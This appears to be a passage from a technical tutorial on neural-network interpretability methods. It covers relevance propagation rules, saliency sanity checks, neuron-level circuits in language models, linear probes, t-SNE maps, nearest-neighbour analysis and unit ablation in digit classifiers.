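The basic rule can produce very large relevances when positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 1, no bias, and two inputs that contribute 6 and −5 to its total of 1. The basic rule assigns them relevances of 6 and −5, and further layers may enlarge these again. The table shows how the main variants treat the same unit.

| Rule | To the input supplying 6 | To the input supplying −5 | Sum |
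|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 0.5 | 4 | −3.33 | 0.67 |
| Gamma, with γ = 1 | 1.71 | −0.71 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, with α = 2 and β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Positive-only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The epsilon rule moves the denominator away from zero by a fixed amount, ε. This shrinks every portion, especially where the total is small, so some relevance is lost. In the XOR example, any ε, however small, removes the explanation for (1, 1), because the output's relevance is 0, and 0 divided by ε is 0. Bach and colleagues left ε out of their digit maps because it lost relevance, particularly when they measured the evidence for a class other than the true one. Some researchers want the damping, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies the rule to ReLU networks with a fairly large ε of 0.1 to get a smoother distribution.

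The alpha-beta rule divides α times a unit's relevance among the inputs that push its total up, and −β times that relevance among the inputs that push it down. In the convention of *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), α − β must equal 1 so that relevance is conserved. According to *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), α = 2 and β = 1 give sharp heatmaps. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives the positive-only rule, which ignores the inputs that push a unit's total down.

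The gamma rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before sharing the score. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) notes that it approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows.

These choices can reverse which input looks more important. Knauth's small network computes x₁ + 4x₂ + 2 at the input (2, 1), so the basic rule divides the output of 8 into 2 for x₁, 4 for x₂ and 2 for the biases. The positive-only rule gives 4.8, 1.6 and 1.6. It makes x₁ look three times as important as x₂ because it leaves out a hidden unit through which x₁ lowers the output.

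In practice, LRP's developers combine rules. *Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016; updated 2019), a guide with code, uses the basic rule near the output, the epsilon rule in the middle and the gamma rule nearer the input. The pixels have a separate rule that accounts for the lowest and highest values a pixel can have. One example is a digit classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 ReLU units and an error rate of 1.6%. The map for a 3 highlights the digit and two horizontal bars of background beside it, where different pixel values would probably have made it an 8.

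### Maps from networks with random weights

A person could draw a convincing heatmap by tracing a digit's strokes, without knowing anything about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, working down from the output layer, and compared each new map with the original. One of their networks was a fully connected MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 2,500 and 1,500 ReLU units and 98.7% accuracy.

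Gradient times input gave a mixed result. Its maps looked surprisingly similar as Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's layers. In a large photograph classifier, the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomized several blocks of layers. The pixel rankings also stayed clearly similar to the original when they ranked pixels by the size of their relevance and ignored its sign. But when they kept the signs, the rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

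In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks on them until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. The digit was still clearly visible in their maps, although many signs had changed.

The digit is visible in the map because gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the image. A blank MNIST pixel with a value of 0 has a relevance of 0 whatever the weights are, so the strokes stand out even if the gradient is noise. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random numbers in place of a gradient. (With pixels coded as −1 and 1, multiplying by the input would change only the gradient's sign, so a map of absolute values would not pick up the outline from the input.) The test therefore shows only that a person looking at the map may be unable to tell whether gradient times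 input ignores the network. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found the same effect with a digit 3 and proposed a modified method that removes the outline when the network has learned from randomized data.

A follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that, of the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradient unmodified respond to random weights. It also cautions that results depend on how one randomizes the weights.

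### Rules that ignore later layers

A more serious problem with the positive-only rule is that it gradually removes information about where the relevance started, and so about which class the heatmap is supposed to explain. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) analysed this problem in *When Explanations Lie*. Because all the rule's portions are positive, each step down through the network is a kind of averaging. Suppose two units, A and B, pass relevance to two units below. A sends 70% of its relevance to the first of them, and B sends 40%. This difference of 30 percentage points is still large enough for the heatmap to show whether the relevance came from A or B. After a second layer with the same percentages, the first unit at the bottom receives 61% of A's relevance and 52% of B's. After a third, the figures are 58.3% and 55.6%. Soon it makes almost no difference where the relevance started.

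Sixt and colleagues prove that products of non-negative matrices converge in this way under mild conditions, which fully connected layers meet. The basic rule produces negative portions, which prevent this convergence.

Their experiments agree with the theory. In VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical on the same image. They also passed pairs of random relevance vectors back through networks and measured how similar each pair became. Even in a network with only four convolutional and two fully connected layers, the median cosine similarity for the positive-only rule was above 0.999999. The popular setting of α = 2 and β = 1 also converged. Of the methods with modified rules, only the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value for a reference input, did not reach a similarity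 of 0.99.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed the flaw because most test images contain a single object, so nobody needed the maps to distinguish between classes. They also accept that the flaw may be harmless in some uses, such as brain scans, where a map may only need to show local signs of disease.

Combined rules like Montavon's are the main remedy LRP's developers offer. They use the basic rule for the last layers, so the choice of class can affect the map. Sixt and colleagues found that combining the basic rule with alpha-beta rules only partly helped. In VGG-16, the maps changed when the weights were random, but the upper layers could only brighten or dim whole areas of the image, without changing which details stood out inside them. In ResNet-50, a deeper network, the convergence remained.

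The argument for modifying the gradient is that it is very noisy in deep networks. Samek, Arras and colleagues, who include three of LRP's inventors, argue in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that explanations based on the plain gradient suffer from this noise, and that LRP's specially designed rules avoid it. The two sides are describing a trade-off, because averaging smooths out noise but also removes information about the later layers. When Sixt and colleagues raised α and β far enough to prevent convergence, the maps became noisy.

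For a small digit classifier, there is little reason to give up the basic rule for one that produces a smoother picture. The basic rule gives the exact terms of the network's formula, and Samek and colleagues acknowledge that a single linear expansion works well for relatively simple functions.

### From pixels to units in language models

The heatmaps use only the last step of the calculation, but LRP also assigns a relevance to every hidden unit, as it did for h₁ and h₂. Researchers now use these intermediate values to find circuits in language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied RelP, a descendant of LRP, to Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters. They traced the hidden units of the small fully connected network in each layer.

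RelP multiplies each unit's activation by a gradient, with two adjustments. Llama's units use a curved function, z × sigmoid(z), and RelP treats the sigmoid factor as a constant. That factor is the ratio of output to input, as in LRP. The units also multiply two quantities, and activation times gradient would count that product twice, so RelP halves the gradient there. These changes keep the total relevance the same from layer to layer. Some relevance is still negative, so the proof about non-negative tables does not apply.

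The main test used sentence openings such as "The parents", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". Arora and colleagues scored the units on 300 pairs of openings that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. Each score was the difference between a unit's activations for the two openings, multiplied by the adjusted gradient. They kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit and tested it on 40 new pairs, using the original model. In one test they ablated the units outside the circuit by setting each to its average activation. A perfect circuit would preserve the model's preference for the right verb. In the other test they ablated the circuit, which should remove the preference.

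About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 units were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, averaged over four types of sentence. The study counts a unit separately at each word position. These circuits were as small as those built from sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. Many researchers had turned to these features because they believed single units could not give sparse circuits.

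Arora and colleagues attribute that belief partly to earlier researchers measuring the output of each fully connected block, after its last weights had mixed the units together. Measuring the units before this mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller, even with integrated gradients, an older scoring method that averages the gradient over several intermediate points. RelP closed the remaining gap between units and autoencoders, and needed one backward pass through the model instead of ten. In two Gemma 2 models, circuits were also much smaller for units than for block outputs.

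The advantage of RelP is less clear for larger parts of a model. On a benchmark for finding circuits of attention heads and whole blocks, its average error was 0.08, the same as the best existing method's. The connections are also less sparse than the units. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring units, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the model's preference.

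A sparse circuit may still be hard to understand, because a unit can respond to several unrelated things. To see whether the units had recognizable roles, Arora and colleagues asked a chat-trained version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 units with high scores. The researchers picked 23 that had meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" unit switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

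The researchers chose the 23 units because of their descriptions, so the experiment provides little evidence about the other 234. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many units for a person to interpret easily.

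## How digit classes separate from one hidden layer to the next

Relevance scores describe a layer one unit at a time, but researchers can also study the layer as a whole. A hidden layer with 1,000 units turns an image into 1,000 activations, which are the coordinates of a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. The images of one digit form a cloud of points. In a trained classifier, the ten clouds usually move apart from one hidden layer to the next, until the output layer can separate them with flat boundaries.

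Linear probes measure how well the digit classes separate, two-dimensional maps display the separation, and nearest-neighbour searches match each image to similar training images. When the network misreads a digit, these methods can also help find the layer where the error appears.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the activations of one layer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. If h is the list of activations in a layer, the probe computes softmax(Wh + b). Training adjusts only W and b, not the network's own weights. The probe's error on new images measures how well flat boundaries separate the classes at that layer.

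The hand-built XOR network has two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). A linear probe can classify at most three of the four inputs correctly from their raw values, but it can classify all four from the hidden layer, where they occupy only three points: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1).

The ReLU makes this possible by bending a line. Without it, the three hidden points would be (0, −1), (1, 0) and (2, 1), which lie on a straight line, and the middle point belongs to a different class from the other two. The ReLU moves the first point up to (0, 0), so the middle point becomes a corner that a straight line can separate from the others. *Origami in N dimensions* (Keup and Helias, 2022) argues that feedforward networks separate classes mainly by repeated folding of this kind.

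Because (0, 1) and (1, 0) map to the same point in the hidden layer, a probe for x₁ does worse there than on the raw inputs. The network computes each layer from the input, so no layer can contain more information about the class than the input does. When probe error falls from one layer to the next, the class information has become easier to extract.

Alain and Bengio used linear probes on a small MNIST classifier with two convolutional layers, in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the image and units at different positions share weights, followed by two fully connected layers. Before training, with random weights, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. The initial 8% is typical of linear classifiers on raw pixels, which get about 90% of MNIST digits right according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). After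 training, the error fell at every step except just before the ReLU of the first fully connected layer, where it rose slightly. Training directly optimizes class separation only at the last layer, so the steady improvement in earlier layers is a by-product.

Alain and Bengio placed probes before and after each ReLU. A layer's totals before the ReLU are a linear function of the activations below, so a probe on those activations can draw any boundary that a probe on the totals can. The step from activations to totals therefore cannot make the classes more separable. If the probe on the totals still has a lower test error, the layer has probably made the boundary easier to learn from a limited number of images.

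Probes can also reveal that part of a network is idle. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately oversized MNIST classifier with 128 layers of 128 units and added a connection that let the signal skip the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the first half.

Separation does not always improve with depth. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) probes networks built from logical operations instead of weighted sums. In randomly wired networks, probe accuracy on small colour photographs improved little after the early layers and then gradually fell. Accuracy rose steadily in a design that gave every layer direct access to the original input.

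### Maps of the hidden layers

In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017) mapped hidden layers with t-SNE, which arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours in the original space stay close. Their fully connected MNIST classifier had four hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units and was 98.5% accurate. They mapped 2,000 test digits and measured the "neighbourhood hit", the average share of a point's six nearest neighbours on the map that are in its class.

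| Map | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 89.1% |
| Last hidden layer before training | 83.8% |
| Last hidden layer after training | 98.4% |

The untrained network produced a map only slightly worse than the raw pixels did, though Rauber and colleagues had expected it to be much worse. Alain and Bengio's probes, by contrast, did better on random layers than on pixels. The two studies used different networks and different measures. A probe can put large weights on the few random units that happen to be useful, while a distance counts every unit equally.

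Rauber and colleagues followed digits from layer to layer on t-SNE maps. Because t-SNE can move whole clusters after a small change in the data, they kept the maps comparable by starting each one from the map of the first hidden layer. They then drew a trail for each digit through all four maps. The classes were already fairly well separated in the first hidden layer. Later layers mainly tightened the clusters and moved some further apart, and few trails crossed from one cluster to another. The shared starting arrangement probably made the clusters look steadier than independent maps would have.

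On photographs of house numbers, a harder task, the neighbourhood hit rose from 52.8% in the first hidden layer to 67.0% in the last.

The maps also helped explain individual errors. The MNIST network classified one test image of a 3 as a 5, an understandable mistake given its shape. On the map of the last hidden layer, the image lay next to the cluster of 5s.

### How the maps distort distances

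A position on a t-SNE map is weak evidence by itself. For each point i, t-SNE scores the closeness of every other point j as

closeness of j to i = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the points in the layer, σᵢ sets the size of the neighbourhood, and the sum covers all points other than i. It then looks for an arrangement on the plane with similar closeness scores. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the scores don't change.

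Suppose points in the same cluster are a distance of 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances, 1 and 9, gives almost equal distances of about 31.64 and 31.76, but t-SNE would still optimize for the same map. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) uses such "impostor" datasets to show that nearly structureless data can produce convincing clusters. It also finds that adding a single point can destroy the clusters on a map, even for a very large dataset. UMAP, a popular alternative, has some of the same problems.

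*EmbedOR* (2025) finds that t-SNE and UMAP also distort real digits, pulling apart some MNIST images that were originally close together. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that the sizes and relative positions of clusters may not match the original space. A wide gap between the 4s and the 9s on a map therefore doesn't prove that the network separates them widely. Principal component analysis, which projects a layer onto the directions in which its activations vary most, cannot push points apart in this way, but it may make separate clusters overlap.

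Rauber and colleagues acknowledge that another run of t-SNE might not produce the same outliers, and they recommend checking the quality of a map before relying on it. They also point out that classes may be easy to separate even if they overlap on the map.

*ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) avoids the need for a projection by changing the network. Each of the ten hidden layers in its MNIST classifier has 784 units, laid out like the pixels of the image. This layout would ordinarily mean little, because the order of units in a fully connected layer is arbitrary. *ConwayNet* adds a fixed rule, inspired by Conway's Game of Life, that adjusts each unit according to the average activity around the same position in the layer below. The shape of the digit remains visible through all ten layers, but the network loses some accuracy on clean images. These pictures show how the modified network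 processes a digit, and an ordinary classifier may process the same digit quite differently.

### Nearest neighbours at each layer

A more direct way to check the misplaced 3 is to measure distances in the layer itself. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, do this at every layer. They store the network's activations for the training images. For a new image, they find the 75 training images with the most similar activations at each layer and note their labels. A person can also look at these neighbours as an explanation by example.

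The method then counts, for each possible class, how many neighbours across all layers have a different label. It compares each count with the counts for a calibration set of 750 digits that the network did not train on. The support for a class is the fraction of calibration digits with a count at least as high for their own class. The method predicts the class with the most support, and that support is called the prediction's credibility.

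Papernot and McDaniel tested this on an MNIST classifier with three convolutional layers and an output layer. Predictions based on the neighbours were 99.1% accurate, and the network's were 99.2% accurate. On images of letters, which belong to none of the ten classes, the average credibility was 6%, while the network's average softmax probability for its top class was 33%. For digits rotated by 45 degrees, the figures were 9% and 31%. Credibility and probability are on different scales, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much better the method is at recognizing unfamiliar images.

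Predictions based on the neighbours were also more accurate than the network's on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to cause errors. Under one attack, the network classified 0.7% of the altered digits correctly, while the neighbours' predictions were correct for 94.4%. Papernot and McDaniel explain that most neighbours in the early layers still belonged to the original class, so the changes had their main effect in later layers. Under another attack, the neighbours' predictions were correct for only 16.8% of the digits, again compared with 0.7% for the network.

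### Following one misread digit

The table gives invented results for a 3 that a classifier with four hidden layers misclassifies as a 5. Each layer has its own probe and set of 75 neighbours.

| Hidden layer | Probe's top class | Neighbours labelled 3 | Neighbours labelled 5 | Other neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 58 | 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 41 | 29 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 24 | 48 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 69 | 1 |

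The probes switch to 5 at the second layer and the neighbours at the third, so the layer where the error appears depends partly on the method. Overall, 142 of the 300 neighbours have labels other than 5 and 172 have labels other than 3, so the neighbour-based prediction is also 5. If only 15 of the 750 calibration digits had at least 142 neighbours with labels different from their own, the credibility would be 2%, which would suggest that the training data hardly support the answer.

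Each probe has its own weights and makes its own errors, so a change in the answer from one probe to the next may not reflect a change that matters for the network's output. A probe with an 8% error rate on raw pixels would misclassify about 800 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, most of which a good network classifies correctly. A change that persists in later probes is therefore more informative than a single wrong answer from an early one.

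*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) makes this idea precise with "prediction depth", the earliest layer at which the neighbours' majority class matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it in every later layer. The digit in the table has a prediction depth of 3. The study used 30 neighbours per layer and tested several networks, including a fully connected one with seven hidden layers of 2,048 ReLU units. Answers that settled in early layers were more likely to be right.

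An input's neighbours may belong to the wrong class from the start. Baldock and colleagues found many such images, including mislabelled ones and birds in flight that looked like aeroplanes. Other images started among neighbours of the right class and moved to the wrong one in later layers. Papernot and McDaniel argue that some layer must introduce each error because the input is by definition in the correct class, but that is true of its label and not always of its neighbours.

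For 100 extreme cases of this second kind, from a dataset of small colour photographs, the network's final output was correct for 25%, but classifying them by their neighbours at the fourth layer was correct for 98%. Baldock and colleagues selected these images partly because the network's early layers had grouped them with their true class when they were in its training set. Because this selection used the true labels and favoured success at early layers, the gain is weak evidence about new images.

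Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, added classifiers to the inner layers of four image networks. For half of the ordinary images that the networks misclassified, at least one inner classifier was correct. Some of those correct answers may have been luck, since each added classifier is another chance to be right.

The dataset may also be at fault. Papernot and McDaniel searched for test digits whose neighbours strongly supported a class other than the official label and found several with wrong or ambiguous labels, including a clear 4 labelled as a 9.

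### Information present and information used

The main objection to probes is that they can find information the network never uses. Suppose the XOR network had a third hidden unit, h₃ = ReLU(x₁), with an output weight of zero. A probe could then recover x₁ perfectly from the hidden layer, even though h₃ has no effect on the output.

For the digit class, this is less of a problem in the last hidden layer, because the output layer is also a linear classifier of those activations. It matters more for earlier layers and for other properties, such as the slant of the handwriting. But even in the last hidden layer, a network may fail to use the information it has. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trains probes on the final layer of a language model in cases where the model chose the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. In one setting, the probe recovered the right answer 73.9%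 of the time. Likewise, a suitable probe on the last hidden layer of a digit classifier could recognize a 3 that the classifier misread.

One reply is to check how much of a probe's success comes from its own training. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to do this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In their language experiments, they gave each word a random label, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers, at similar accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) supports using controls but objects to this one because a word's real category can change with context, while its control label stays fixed.

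A control task can show that a probe is memorizing, but not what the network learned. To find that out, researchers compare the trained network with an untrained copy. In Alain and Bengio's network, a probe on random, untrained layers made a quarter as many errors as a probe on raw pixels. In *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025), probes on two small fully connected networks classified artificial data perfectly before and throughout training, so their accuracy didn't show what training had changed. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes for drug-likeness scored about the same on a trained network that designs molecules (0.586) as on an untrained one (0.581).

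*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends making such comparisons routine. Its title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to social situations. Similarly, a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of a language model with random weights.

If a trained layer does better than its untrained copy, training has made the information easier to extract, but the later layers may still ignore it. To test whether they use it, researchers remove the information and see whether the output changes. This resembles ablation, except that the target is usually a direction, a weighted combination of units. If w is a direction of length 1 and a is the list of activations, then

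a − (w · a)w

removes everything that a probe could read along w. For the misread 3, w could be the direction that best separates 3s from 5s at the second hidden layer. Running the remaining layers on the altered activations would show whether the network still answers 5.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied this idea to a language model and found that high probe accuracy did not mean that the model used the information for its main task. But a removal test can mislead. The output may stay the same because the information survives along other directions, or change because the removal damaged something else. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) therefore stresses that a removal has to be complete and selective.

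The early methods often fell short of this standard. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares an older technique, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes the direction it finds, with two more precise ones. In two of three cases, removing random directions affected the model's main task more than the older technique did, so the older technique's effect was not good evidence that the model used the information. Neither newer technique had this problem.

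A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. XOR's raw inputs fully determine its output, yet no linear probe can extract that output from them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar case in language models, where a nonlinear probe recovered grammatical structure more accurately than linear ones. More flexible probes can find more of the information in a layer, but they also do more of the computation themselves.

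## Removing units one at a time from a 30-unit digit classifier

Deleting a direction from a layer tests whether later layers use the information along it. A simpler version of the test removes a single unit, usually by setting its activation to 0, which is called zero ablation. This needs no gradients or extra training, so a researcher can easily repeat it for every unit in a small classifier. Interpreting the results is harder, because units work together and because accuracy over a whole test set can hide what a unit does for one image.

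### Removing a unit from the XOR network

The hand-built XOR network computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ − 2h₂. The table gives its output after each possible removal.

| x₁ | x₂ | Correct output | Without h₂ | Without h₁ | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Without h₂, the network still gets three of the four inputs right, because h₂ is off for those three, but it gets the fourth wrong. The 75% accuracy could be misread as a sign that h₂ contributes modestly on every input, so anyone tracing a particular input needs the effect of the removal on that input as well as the average.

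The last column shows that the effects of removing units are not additive. Removing h₁ leaves one correct answer, but removing h₂ as well raises the number to two. For (1, 1), the two units cancel each other, so the output is right when both are present or both are absent.

The choice of 0 as the replacement value also matters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that zeroing units can lead to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with those from other inputs.

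### Twenty removals from a trained network

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a fully connected MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 20 and 10 ReLU units. It classified 94.6% of the 10,000 test digits correctly. To remove a unit, they set all its incoming weights to 0. Because the network had no biases, the unit's total and activation were then 0 for every image. They removed the 20 units in the first hidden layer one at a time and tested the network on all the test digits after each removal. The table gives five of the results.

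| Unit removed | Fall in overall accuracy (percentage points) | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each fell by more than 80 points |
| 3 | 25.4 | 5 improved by 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | Errors mainly on some of the 1s, 6s and 9s |
| 19 | 11.6 | Errors mainly on 1s |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little effect |

Unit 12 mattered for several digits. Without it, accuracy on 6s and 8s also fell by about 30 points, while accuracy on each remaining digit fell by less than 10. Unit 19 was much more specialized. Removing it lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, which is roughly what the network would lose by getting every 1 wrong, since 1s make up about 11% of the test set.

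Units 11, 13 and 18 mattered about as little as unit 6. The incoming weights of all four had hardly changed from their random initial values. Meyes and colleagues trained 20 more networks and found that, across the networks' 400 first-layer units, accuracy tended to fall more when they removed a unit whose weights had changed more during training. One possible reason is that a ReLU unit gets no training signal from images for which it is off. A unit that is off for nearly all images when training begins will keep its initial weights and contribute little.

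The improvement on 5s is harder to interpret, because accuracy on 5s counts only images of 5s, and a network that answered "5" to everything would get all of them right. Removing unit 3 may just have made the network answer "5" more often, correctly for a few 5s and wrongly for many other digits. The overall fall of 25.4 points is consistent with this. Meyes and colleagues suggest instead that training gets many digits right at the expense of a few, and they hope that carefully chosen removals could raise a network's accuracy above its trained level.

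### Why removing two units can do more damage than expected

Meyes and colleagues also removed pairs of first-layer units. Removing some pairs did more damage than the two single removals combined, and the excess was largest for units 4 and 16. Removing units 12 and 19 together made the network misclassify more than half of the 6s it had still classified correctly after either single removal. Removing a pair could also help more than the two single removals combined. Accuracy on 5s rose by 3.14 points when unit 5 was removed, by 0.45 points when unit 10 was removed, and by 5.16 points when both were removed.

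The proposed explanation is redundancy. If two units both represent a feature that identifies a 6, the network can lose either one and still recognize the digit, failing only when it loses both. Removing units one at a time would then make each unit look unimportant even though the network depends on the pair.

Redundancy in this sense isn't the only possible cause, because each image is scored as either right or wrong. Suppose the logit for "6" leads its nearest rival by 5, and two units each contribute 3 to that lead. Removing either unit leaves a lead of 2, so the answer stays the same. Removing both leaves a deficit of 1, so the answer changes. The two effects on the logits add up exactly, even though only the double removal causes an error. The units might respond to quite different parts of the digit. An excess loss of accuracy therefore shows that the network can do without either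 unit alone, but not that the two units do the same job.

Twenty units have only 190 pairs but over a million subsets. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the effects of removing many such subsets with Shapley values, a measure from game theory. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in performance from adding it to the units already present, across all possible orders of adding the units.

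In the XOR network, adding h₁ first raises the number of correct answers from two to three, and adding it after h₂ raises the number from one to four. Its Shapley value is the average of 1 and 3, which is 2. Adding h₂ first loses one correct answer, and adding it after h₁ gains one, so its Shapley value is 0. Yet the complete network misclassifies (1, 1) when h₂ is removed. Averaging over combinations addresses some problems with single removals, but it can hide a unit's role in the trained network.

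Dixit and colleagues estimated Shapley values for the units in MNIST classifiers with a hidden layer of 200 units. They trained some networks normally and others with regularization, a penalty on large weights. Removing the 40 units with the highest values lowered the regularized networks' accuracy to chance, while the ordinary networks still classified about half the digits correctly. Removing the other 160 units had no effect on the regularized networks and only a slight effect on the ordinary ones. The number of units a network relies on therefore depends partly on its training.

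Recognizing a 9 involved the most units and recognizing a 1 the fewest. The classifier relied on many of the same units to recognize similar-looking digits, such as 4 and 9.

### Do units that respond to one class matter most?

Unit 19 is easy to describe because its removal mainly affects one digit. Researchers often look for units like this, on the assumption that a unit with a clear preference for one class must be important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested that assumption. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

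selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation for all the other classes. A unit that averages 4 on images of 1s and 1 on other digits has a selectivity of (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6. The measure is 0 for a unit with the same average for every class and 1 for a unit that only one class can turn on. Morcos and colleagues point out that it isn't a complete measure of information, since a unit that carries a little information about every class gets a low score.

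They then zeroed units one at a time and recorded how much the network's loss, a measure of its errors, increased. In a large MNIST classifier, with up to 2,048 units in a layer, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in loss was 0.095, where 1 would mean that both measures put the units in the same order and 0 would mean no tendency either way. Many highly selective units made almost no difference when zeroed. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less.

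The study mainly examined memorization. As Morcos and colleagues removed units, networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorize, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images also lost less accuracy from removals than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might harm a network, and that studying them could mislead researchers about how the network works.

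Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found that comparing units from different layers partly explains the weak link between selectivity and importance. They trained 50 MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 units each and ranked the units by related measures of selectivity and information. They then removed more and more units in order of rank, because they expected redundancy to hide the effect of single removals. A high rank was a poor guide to importance across the whole network, but within each layer of the ReLU networks, more selective units tended to matter more.

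Both results can be true at once. Suppose two units in the first hidden layer have selectivities of 0.2 and 0.3, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points, respectively. Two units in the second layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, the more selective unit matters more, but across all four units, the more selective ones tend to matter less. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses in the combined data. It plausibly explains both results because units generally become more selective in later layers, while Morcos and colleagues found that removing units from earlier layers did more damage.

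This result may not hold for other networks. Morcos and colleagues also checked their convolutional networks layer by layer and found no relationship in the later layers between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it. The early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation.

### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) gave a different reply in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They agreed that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much overall accuracy fell when it was removed, but argued that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. In one example, they took a convolutional network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place and removed a unit that responded to beds. (A "unit" in these networks is a filter that the network applies at every position in the image.) Overall accuracy fell only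 from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15.

Such damage barely changes the average because there are so many classes. If all classes have the same number of images, a fall of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points. Each MNIST digit makes up about a tenth of the test set, so the loss of 1s when unit 19 was removed clearly lowered overall accuracy.

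Removing a single unit from the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points in over half of the cases. Removing a more selective unit tended to reduce accuracy more on the worst-affected class. Zhou and colleagues also used a unit's selectivity for each class to predict which class its removal would affect most. A simple model trained on three networks identified that class correctly for 38% of the units in two others, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes.

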